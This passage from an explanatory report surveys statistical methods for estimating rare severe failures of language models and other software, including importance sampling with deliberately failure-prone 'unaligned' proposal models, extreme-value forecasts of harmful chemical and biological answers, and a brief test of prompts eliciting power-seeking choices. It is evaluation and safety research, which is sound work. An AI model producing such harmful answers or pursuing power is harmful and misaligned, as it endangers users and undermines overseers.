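The number of runs can therefore greatly overstate the amount of evidence. The agents in *One Success Isn't Reliability* made 10,140 attempts each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of its attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.1% to 49.4% after accounting for the repetition. About 960 independent attempts would have given an equally wide interval. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 prompts 100 times each and finds no failures in the million conversations. If failures depend almost entirely on the prompt, the upper bound on the failure rate is closer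 to three per 10,000 than to three per million.

Time can also link failures. Daniels and Tudor, who doubt that such statistics suit software at all, describe a program that mishandles 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and a failure the next day. The rule of three works quite well for one copy, since its bound allows a failure every 11,680 hours. But 1,000 copies would have run for 35 million hours without failure, apparently lowering the bound a thousandfold, and then all failed on the same day, because adding copies increases the exposure to different inputs but not to different dates.

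Daniels and Tudor consider this a reason to reject most software failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini reply to such critics that probability is still the natural way to express the uncertainty, including doubts about the assumptions. The leap-year program partly supports both sides. The calculation for 1,000 copies is badly wrong, but the error comes from assuming that the copies fail independently. An assessor who counted days instead of copy-hours would have avoided it.

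### Mistakes by the judge

A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If the judge catches a fraction c of them, the upper bound becomes 3/(cn). For example, if the judge catches 30% of severe failures, the bound after a million apparently clean conversations is ten per million instead of three.

To estimate c, the developer needs examples of severe failures, but a system that seldom fails produces few. Examples from older models or deliberate attacks may be easier for the judge to detect than failures that occur in use. Zhao points out that comparing several judges cannot reveal a bias they all share, so experts also have to check some cases independently.

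More testing does not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software error stops the test system from recording any failures. The record would then be clean however often the learned system failed, so another million clean tests would not reduce the doubt. The developer would have to plant some known failures and see whether the test system reports them.

### Changes in use

A clean record covers the inputs that testers actually tried. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, show how to update the estimate for driverless cars when they move to a new city. They divide the possible driving situations into classes. If class i has passed tᵢ tests without failure, its estimated pfd is 1/(tᵢ + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule. The overall estimate is

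Σ pᵢ/(tᵢ + 2)

where pᵢ is the share of class i in the operational profile.

The same formula applies to a chatbot. Suppose it has passed 999,900 tests on ordinary questions and 100 on drug doses, and that one real question in 10,000 concerns doses. The estimated pfd is about two per million, half of it from the dose questions. If a pharmacy chain then adopts the chatbot and dose questions grow to 1% of use, the estimate rises to about 99 per million, even though no failure has occurred and the model has not changed. Another 10,000 clean tests on dose questions would bring the estimate back to about two per million, whereas 10,000 more on ordinary questions would make almost no difference.

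Haensel and colleagues propose using data from the whole fleet to detect such changes and decide where to add tests. The result depends on how finely the assessor divides the inputs. Laplace's rule gives every untested class a pfd of one half, so a finer division produces a more cautious estimate. A division that is too coarse can hide a dangerous class inside a well-tested one.

### Changes to the model

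According to Daniels and Tudor, a reliability claim applies only to the tested version of the software, and any change restarts the count unless the developer can show that the old evidence still holds. They compare two programs that each run for 10,000 hours. The first never fails, while the second fails ten times and its developers fix the cause each time. Neither has any known defects at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to fail again in the next 10,000 hours.

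For a language model service, many changes could restart the count. Zhao includes changes to the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the documents the model can look up and the rules that decide which model answers a request. Any of these changes may alter the failure rate, and users may not know that one has been made.

Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day and replaces its model every week. If the old version had no severe failures in its seven billion conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate is three per seven billion. The new version's bound has to come from its own tests. After a million tests without a severe failure, that bound is three per million, about 7,000 times as high as the old version's.

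An assessor could carry over some of the old evidence by claiming, for example, 90% confidence that the new version fails no more than once in a million conversations. Conservative Bayesian inference would then give the new tests more weight, as in the earlier example. But the claim would need evidence that updates seldom make severe failures more common, and the regressions between model versions in the last section are some reason for caution.

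## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A record without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, by the 3/n rule. A developer would need about 100 million conversations to estimate a rate of one failure per million conversations by counting failures, with a relative standard error of 10%.

Rare-event estimators aim to use far fewer samples. Most of them use the probabilities that a language model calculates for every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. A tester who can read those probabilities learns something even from outputs that did not fail.

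### Rare outputs and rare inputs

The probability of failure on demand is Σ P(x) · q(x), where P(x) is how often input x comes up and q(x) is the chance that the system fails on it. Some methods estimate q(x) for one fixed input. Others try to estimate the whole sum, or how bad the worst inputs will be.

A tester who tries each input only once can badly misjudge q(x). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. They looked first at each model's most likely answer, then at 10,000 random answers to each request:

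| Model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even exact values of q(x) for a sample of inputs can give the wrong overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on one input in 100,000, and once in 100 million tries on the rest. Its overall failure rate is about one per million, and nearly all of that comes from the rare inputs. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing every dangerous one. In that case, the tester will report one failure per 100 million, which is about 100 times too low.

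Real models can be this uneven. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a rewording with much the same meaning raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst inputs in a large deployment from a small test. They call the probability that an input x produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, q(x). The largest q(x) in a sample tends to grow with the sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very bad input.

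To forecast this growth, they convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions ln S(ψ) is nearly a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n inputs should score about as high as the level that only one input in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability at that level, rearranging gives

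−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The slope a is negative, so k is positive and Q(n) rises with n.

Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in inputs then multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds:

| Inputs | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 |
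| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 |

The same line also gives the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the rest of the test data, it gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers n inputs once each:

1 − (1 − q(x₁)) · (1 − q(x₂)) · … · (1 − q(xₙ))

This chance can be high even if no single input is dangerous.

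Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they chose one harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would write it in response to a question, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They then used the probabilities from 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions.

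The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been very far off. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that used 1,000 questions to predict the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

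One fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful answers in general, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

In a milder setting, they also tested whether system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medicine, might lead a model to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. When no tested prompt had made that answer more likely than not, the worst-case forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

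The method's weakness is that ten inputs determine the whole line. If one input in 50,000 triggers a different kind of failure, a test of 1,000 inputs will probably miss it, and the line will not account for it. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and "deployment" inputs from the same source. They did not study what happens when people change how they use the model or when attackers adapt to it.

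Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 inputs to a billion means extending the line across six orders of magnitude, though they suggest that forecasts for billions of inputs would need only slightly more extrapolation. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and longer forecasts overshot by more.

### Importance sampling

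A different approach makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Fix one input, and let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y. F(y) is 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is not. The probability of failure on this input is

μ = Σ p(y) · F(y)

Now take a second model, called the proposal, which fails more often and produces y with probability r(y). It is usually an altered copy of the first. Multiplying and dividing each term by r(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

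μ = Σ r(y) · [p(y)/r(y)] · F(y)

This is an average over the proposal's outputs, so a tester can draw N outputs from the proposal and estimate μ as

(1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) · F(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/r(y)

The weight w(y) corrects for how much more often the proposal produces output y than the original model does. The original model only has to compute the probability that it would have written each failure the proposal wrote, so it never has to produce a failure during the test.

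Suppose the true probability of failure is one in a million, and the proposal makes every failing output 100,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its outputs fail. About 100 of 1,000 outputs will then be failures, each with a weight of 0.00001. Their weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million. The standard error is about 9.5% of the true value. The tester would need about 111 million outputs from the original model to get the same standard error.

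The ideal proposal would produce nothing but failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal μ, and one sample would give the exact answer. But the tester would have to know μ already to build it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show how real proposals fall short of this ideal. The variance of the estimate, as a multiple of μ², is

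(1/N) · [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

where s is the share of the proposal's outputs that fail. D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if it multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example above, s is 0.1 and D is zero, which gives 9/1,000, the square of 9.5%.

Long outputs make D hard to control because the weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% on every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token answer is off by a factor of about 20,000.

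Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the five models in the first table. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on two of the models, and it helped most where those failures were rarest.

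Counting failures in ordinary samples cannot confirm the smallest estimates. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples contains one failure on average, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which they counted no failures. Some of their published estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4.

Their results also depend on an automatic judge. Importance sampling estimates how often the original model would produce an output that the judge flags, so false alarms can still outnumber rare failures, however good the proposal distribution is.

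Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate independently. Their main event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. At each position in an ordinary output, the model's probabilities give the chance that this token comes next. Adding up these chances until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over many outputs, estimates the probability of the event even if the token never appears in any of them. For the rarest events they report, the standard error of this reference value was about 1%.

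They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For single-token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to train the proposal. For a typical event rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, the error with 128 samples per estimate stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs.

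The saving is remarkable, but these events were unusually easy to target. The training signal was the probability of the target token, which the model computes at every step. A developer worried about an agent deleting a customer's database has no comparable number to train on. Yang and colleagues suggest targeting a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, and report that in preliminary experiments with broader targets, accuracy fell as the mismatch grew.

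### When the proposal misses a route to failure

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose once in a million answers to a certain question. In 20% of these failures it misplaces a decimal point, and in the other 80% it confuses two drugs. The tester's proposal raises the decimal error to 10% of outputs but leaves the drug confusion as rare as before.

A run of 1,000 outputs will contain about 100 decimal errors and almost certainly no confused drugs. The estimate will be 0.2 per million, a fifth of the true rate. In about one run in 1,250, a confused drug turns up. Its weight is 1, because the proposal did not make it more likely, so the estimate jumps to about one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the true rate. The average over all runs equals the true rate, but a tester who does one run will almost always get an estimate that is too low.

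A typical run shows no sign of the problem, because it contains plenty of failures with equal weights and the calculated standard error is under 10%. But D is about 80,000, so the true variance is 800μ², only 20% lower than the 1,000μ² from 1,000 ordinary samples.

The estimator's average is correct only if the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model into the proposal. The proposal in the drug example also meets this condition, so meeting it does not protect a tester with a limited number of samples. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot tell from the weights in a sample whether the proposal has covered failures missing from that sample.

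The best experimental evidence of such misses comes from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They wanted to know how often a model still fails after fine-tuning has made a flaw rare. ALE uses a series of related models numbered by α, with the fine-tuned model at −1, its predecessor at 0, and models that fail more often at higher values. The logarithm of the failure rate P(α) is often close to a straight line over part of this range, so a tester can measure the rate at a point α* where failures are common and extrapolate down to a target β:

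P(β) ≈ P(α*) · e^((β − α*)s)

Here s is the slope of the line at α*. Measuring the slope would normally take several batches of outputs at different values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that s equals the average, over the failures at α*, of how fast each output's log-probability changes with α. One batch of about 1,000 outputs therefore gives both the rate and the slope.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. If the failure rate fell by a factor of five with each step of α, the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps away, would fail about 17 times per million outputs. If the factor were six, the estimate would be about 6 per million, so it is sensitive to modest errors in the factor.

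In 37 of 41 test cases, all on Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The rarest failures had rates of a few per 100,000. The same outputs also gave an importance-sampling estimate for each case. Some results for longer pieces of code are below. Coverage is the share of the target model's known failures that also appeared, as the same program, among the more error-prone model's failures.

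| Coverage | Failure rate from direct count | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.00010 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.0039 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.00019 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count, far below the true value. In the second row, the estimate was too high because one rare failure accounted for all of it. Importance sampling was the better method where coverage was nearly complete. However, Reichherzer and colleagues could measure coverage only because they had already counted the target's failures directly, and a developer who had done that would not need an estimate.

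Extrapolation can still be accurate when coverage is poor because it needs only the trend in the failure rate, but the third row shows that its estimate can also be far too low. Disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning, but both can be wrong even when they agree, as they roughly did in the third row.

The problem remains when the search does not use a trained proposal. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary text and repeatedly rewrite its ending. They accept or reject each change so that unusual texts become more common by a known factor, then reweight the results to correct for this. They tried the method on a tiny model trained on children's stories, looking for text that was unusually hard to read. Yang and colleagues tested the approach on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000,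 and it found none. They suspect that small edits rarely reach isolated groups of failures.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

A one in a million event can also be the last of six steps that each have a one in ten chance. If reaching each level requires passing the one before, the probability of reaching the last level is

P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · … · P(Eₘ | Eₘ₋₁)

In adaptive multilevel splitting, the tester sets the levels during the run, using a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure. The tester draws 1,000 samples and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the first level. The tester then copies the 100 samples to get back to 1,000 and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that lowers a score below the level. The tester repeats the selection, copying and changes until samples start to reach the failure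 threshold. If 100 of the 1,000 samples are failures after five rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 100/1,000, or one in a million.

This takes about 6,000 samples, plus any extra needed to vary the copies. If the rounds were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the true value, and ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million samples to match that. The real error is larger because copies of the same survivor resemble one another.

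Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting to search over inputs, with each model always giving its most likely answer. Their method, RareTrap, needs no access to a model's probabilities, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. The failures they studied were extremely long answers and, for the open models, endless repetition. Answer length provides a natural score. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

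However, the inputs were artificial. RareTrap uses a separate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and the failure probabilities depend on which model is chosen. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and are not estimates of how often the failures happen in use.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written answers to a fixed input. Each of N answers starts with a weight of 1/N. After the model has written a few tokens of each, the method groups the answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies or drops answers so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. The model continues writing, and the process repeats until the answers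 are complete. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the answers that failed.

Suppose that 98 of 100 partial answers look ordinary and two look suspicious. The method runs 50 continuations from each group. Each ordinary continuation has a weight of 0.0196 and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.0004, so the groups' total weights remain 0.98 and 0.02. If five of the suspicious continuations end in failure and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

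The estimate is correct on average however the method forms the groups, because the original model writes every token and each group keeps its total weight, but poor groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that produced about 12 toxic stories per million from one opening. When they grouped partial stories by the model's internal state early on and by a toxicity score later, the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. It was 0.38 times as efficient with the toxicity score alone and 0.18 times with random groups, where the estimate was zero in 91% of runs.

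Even the best version was imprecise. Its estimates averaged 13 per million over 40 runs, with a standard deviation of 20 per million. The reference value was also uncertain, because it came from about 13 failures in a million ordinary samples.

The method's advantage over importance sampling is clearer when the definition of failure changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after drawing the samples, which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. Weighted ensemble estimates from the old samples were mostly within 2% of the new rate. Two methods with proposals built for the old threshold underestimated it by about 60%, because those proposals rarely produced the milder failures that now counted. This is a practical reason to set the criterion for severe failure before building a proposal.

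### Estimates from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed a simpler version of the problem. A model receives a random input from a specified distribution and always outputs its most likely next token, and the tester estimates the probability that this output is a particular rare token. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some of Wu and Hilton's estimators searched for inputs that would produce the token and reweighted them. For the rarest tokens, these searches often found no such inputs, so the estimate was zero.

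Another of their estimators works on the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally on the way to an output. It splits the final activations for each input into a part aᵢ that points towards the target token and a remainder bᵢ. It then combines every a with every b:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ F(aᵢ + bⱼ)

where F is 1 if the combined activations would make the model choose the token. A thousand inputs thus give a million combinations, some of which may reach a failure that none of the original inputs did. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent. If they are not, many combinations could never occur in the real model, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate rare events.

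They instead fit a probability distribution to the activations and apply adaptive multilevel splitting to it. This avoids combining unrelated parts, but the estimate is accurate only if the fitted distribution is accurate in its extreme tail, where there are few data. Their tests used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and an event whose true probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. That event was also much simpler than a harmful answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long and take many forms.

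### Scoring the estimates

Parulekar and Liu had to decide how to compare errors before they could say which method was best. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. Squared error treats estimates of zero and two in a million as equally good, though only the estimate of zero suggests that the failure cannot happen. Comparing logarithms fixes this but gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton preferred the Itakura–Saito loss, which has the same problem. They got around it by first adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

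Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability μ and an estimate m, the penalty is

∫ (t − μ)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = μ to t = m

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when m is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low receive equal penalties when α is 1.5. When α is 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large. To average over events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by μ^(α−2), so that errors of the same factor count about equally for rarer and more common events. An optional setting gives the rarest events more weight.

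Which method did better depended on α. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, the splitting method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the activation method could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer such a method, as long as nobody treats its output as a best guess.

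A limited number of trial runs may also miss rare, enormous errors. Yang and colleagues therefore report the error that 95% of runs stay within, measured in orders of magnitude. This measure is stable, but it would make the proposal that missed most of the wrong drug doses look more accurate than it is. That estimator is five times too low in nearly every run, so the measure would show an error of 0.7 orders of magnitude and ignore the occasional estimate 1,000 times too high. Mean squared error would reveal the problem only if the tester did enough runs to see one of these very high estimates.

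### Checks against real use

Researchers have checked these estimates against large samples and against calculated probabilities, but not against failures counted in a released service. Jones and colleagues say that simulating a real deployment would be too expensive. Eshra and colleagues say that OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating conversations like those in actual use, but that the simulation is less precise for very rare behaviour.

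A developer with records of real conversations could attempt the missing check by publishing a forecast before release and counting failures afterwards. At a forecast rate of one severe failure per million conversations, the developer would have to read about a million random conversations to find one, so it would need an automatic detector, which could miss some failures.

Such a check would therefore be better at showing that a forecast is too low than at showing that it is right. If the forecast were one failure per billion conversations and investigators confirmed 50 in the first billion, the forecast would clearly be too low. If they found none, the forecast might be right, or the detector might have missed the same kinds of failure as the estimator.

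## Unexplored inputs and monitoring after release

The estimates in the last section all start from inputs that a tester can sample or describe. After release, people also give the system inputs that nobody tested or imagined. A developer can estimate how often such inputs will occur, but not what the system will do with them.

### The missing mass

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 logged uses of a chatbot into kinds, such as "asks for a drug dose" or "wants a poem translated", and finds 200 kinds that came up exactly once. The missing mass is the probability that the next use is of a kind not yet in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of uses:

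200/10,000 = 2%

According to *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented such estimators while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

To derive the estimate, let pᵢ be the probability that a use is of kind i, and assume that uses are independent. The chance that n uses include none of kind i is (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected missing mass is

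Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because it includes kinds that nobody has seen. But kind i comes up exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

This is the expected missing mass after n − 1 uses, which for a large log is practically the same as after n. One can also see this by checking, for each use in the log, whether its kind appears anywhere else. For 200 of the 10,000 uses it does not, so each of those would have been new if it had come last.

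The estimate does not show whether the system fails on new kinds of use. If it failed on all of them, they would cause failures in at most about 2% of uses. If the chatbot fails on 1% of uses of new kinds and 0.01% of other uses, new kinds cause 200 failures per million uses and familiar kinds cause 98. The estimate also does not measure how severe those failures are.

The estimated missing mass depends heavily on how the developer defines a kind of input. If every distinct wording counts as one, nearly every use is new and the missing mass is close to 100%. If the kinds are just 20 broad topics, it is close to zero. A useful definition would group inputs that the model handles in the same way, but developers rarely know which inputs those are. As with any test record, the estimate applies to future use only if the log comes from the same operational profile.

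### The risk left after automated testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the idea to fuzzing, which tests a program by sending it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checking for crashes. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species the sample has missed. In his main example, a "species" is a combination of the path taken through the program's code and whether the program crashed.

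He ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week. These are the results from the first day:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 0.000007 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.0000008 |

The library never crashed. Any crash would have counted as a new species, so the last column is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

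The Good–Turing figure is not a very tight limit. If the inputs were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule of three would give a 95% bound of about 0.00000002 after 24 hours, which is about 30 times lower. The Good–Turing figure is more useful for deciding whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour. Both figures apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate, which may look nothing like the images people open.

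Estimating the number of unseen kinds is harder than estimating their total probability. Böhme used a formula from ecology that also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice. It gave an estimate of about 6,370 paths that AFL could reach after 12 hours of data, and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate, and the estimated total was 5,408.

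The ordinary estimate can also be badly wrong when one input reveals many new things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) imagine a program whose 100th test enters a rarely used part of the code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 tests gives a discovery "probability" of 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are three, which gives a sensible estimate of 0.03. A developer sorting conversations could likewise count each conversation once, however many new topics it contains.

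On eight real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. But it still greatly overestimated the chance of finding a new bug, because most new behaviour is harmless and is therefore much more likely to appear than a failure. In four programs with known bugs, its average error was 39 to 348 times the true chance, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the ordinary estimate. Lee and Böhme also point out that the ordinary estimate can be too low when a fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has already found, so it isn't a safe upper limit in that case.

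### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers of driverless cars have often relied on driving the cars, waiting for failures and fixing them. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this may achieve very little. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and that their developers test for a billion miles:

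| | Few kinds of surprise | Very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind comes up once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind seen | Over 20 billion | 1.01 million |

Koopman says only that, with luck, the first car's developers fix all the bugs. The figure of 20 billion miles follows if every fix works perfectly, because each kind of surprise has about a one in 22,000 chance of escaping the test. The second car's developers fix about 1,000 kinds of surprise, ten times as many as the first car's developers, but their car becomes only about 1% safer.

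A kind of surprise that causes failures at rate λ goes unseen through an exposure of t with probability e^(−λt), as in the derivation of Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. Fixing surprises as they appear therefore works well when most of the failure rate comes from kinds with λt well above one, and barely helps when most of it comes from kinds with λt far below one. For the second car, fixing would remove 63% of the surprises after 100 billion miles of driving and 95% after 300 billion.

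A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 2,000 years to cover 100 billion miles. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day reaches 100 billion in 100 days. The same tail of rare failures can therefore be too long for a car company to work through but manageable for a large chatbot service, if people notice the failures.

The Good–Turing method can distinguish Koopman's two cases. If the developers divide the number of kinds of surprise that appeared exactly once by the miles driven, they can estimate the surprise rate that would remain after perfectly fixing every kind seen. The first car would almost certainly have no kinds that appeared exactly once. The second would have about 990, or 0.99 per million miles, so the developers could see that fixing every kind seen would hardly help. This works only if they keep recording repeats, because if they fix each kind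 when it first appears, every kind appears only once in both cases.

The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 groups of 100, and one fix removes a whole group. Each group comes up once in a billion miles on average, so a billion miles of testing would remove about 63% of the surprises instead of 1%. The benefit of testing therefore depends heavily on whether patches generalise. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position paper, recommends using observed road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and says that cars will need to detect when they encounter a surprise.

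In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", but he is more confident in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies have realised there are too many rare situations to catch them all. Many are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks like a construction worker holding one, but a car should drive on after stopping for the first and stay stopped for the second. Koopman accepts that companies need to catch only enough of these cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks reaching that point is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

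Some failures do not fit the heavy-tail explanation because they happen often enough to be found. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) says the industry's problem is that the same accidents keep happening, and mentions more than 20 incidents involving stopped school buses in one school year. Koopman cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses and failed. He suspects that the way companies now train such systems makes unwanted behavior hard to remove. Fixing a recurring failure would noticeably lower the failure rate, however many kinds of rare failure remained.

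Fixing a system until it passes a set of simulations cannot show that it will work in situations outside that set, just as rerunning reported conversations cannot show whether a patch generalises. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox".

### Detecting a change in a low failure rate

After an update, a developer wants to know quickly whether severe failures have become more common. The developer cannot rely on an ordinary 5% significance test run every morning, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test accounts for the repeated testing.

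Suppose the old version of a chatbot had one severe failure per million conversations, and the developer wants to know whether the new version has two. If failures are independent and there have been k of them in t million conversations, the evidence for the higher rate over the lower one is the ratio of the probabilities that the two rates give to this record:

2^k · e^(−t)

Each failure doubles the ratio, and each million conversations divides it by about 2.7. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the developer decides that the rate has doubled once the ratio reaches 19, and that it has not once the ratio falls to 1/19. Under either rate, the chance of the wrong decision is then about 5% at most. Between those limits, the developer keeps counting:

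| Conversations so far | Decide that the rate is still one per million | Decide that it has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Not yet possible | 6 or more failures |
| 3 million | No failures | 9 or more |
| 5 million | 2 or fewer | 12 or more |
| 10 million | 10 or fewer | 19 or more |

On average, the test takes roughly eight million conversations to reach a decision, whichever of the two rates is true. A fixed-length test would need about 17 million for the same error rates. A test designed to detect a tenfold increase would finish much sooner, usually after only two to four failures, or about a quarter of a million conversations. Confirming that a patch has halved the rate takes longer, about 18 million conversations, because few failures occur while the developer waits.

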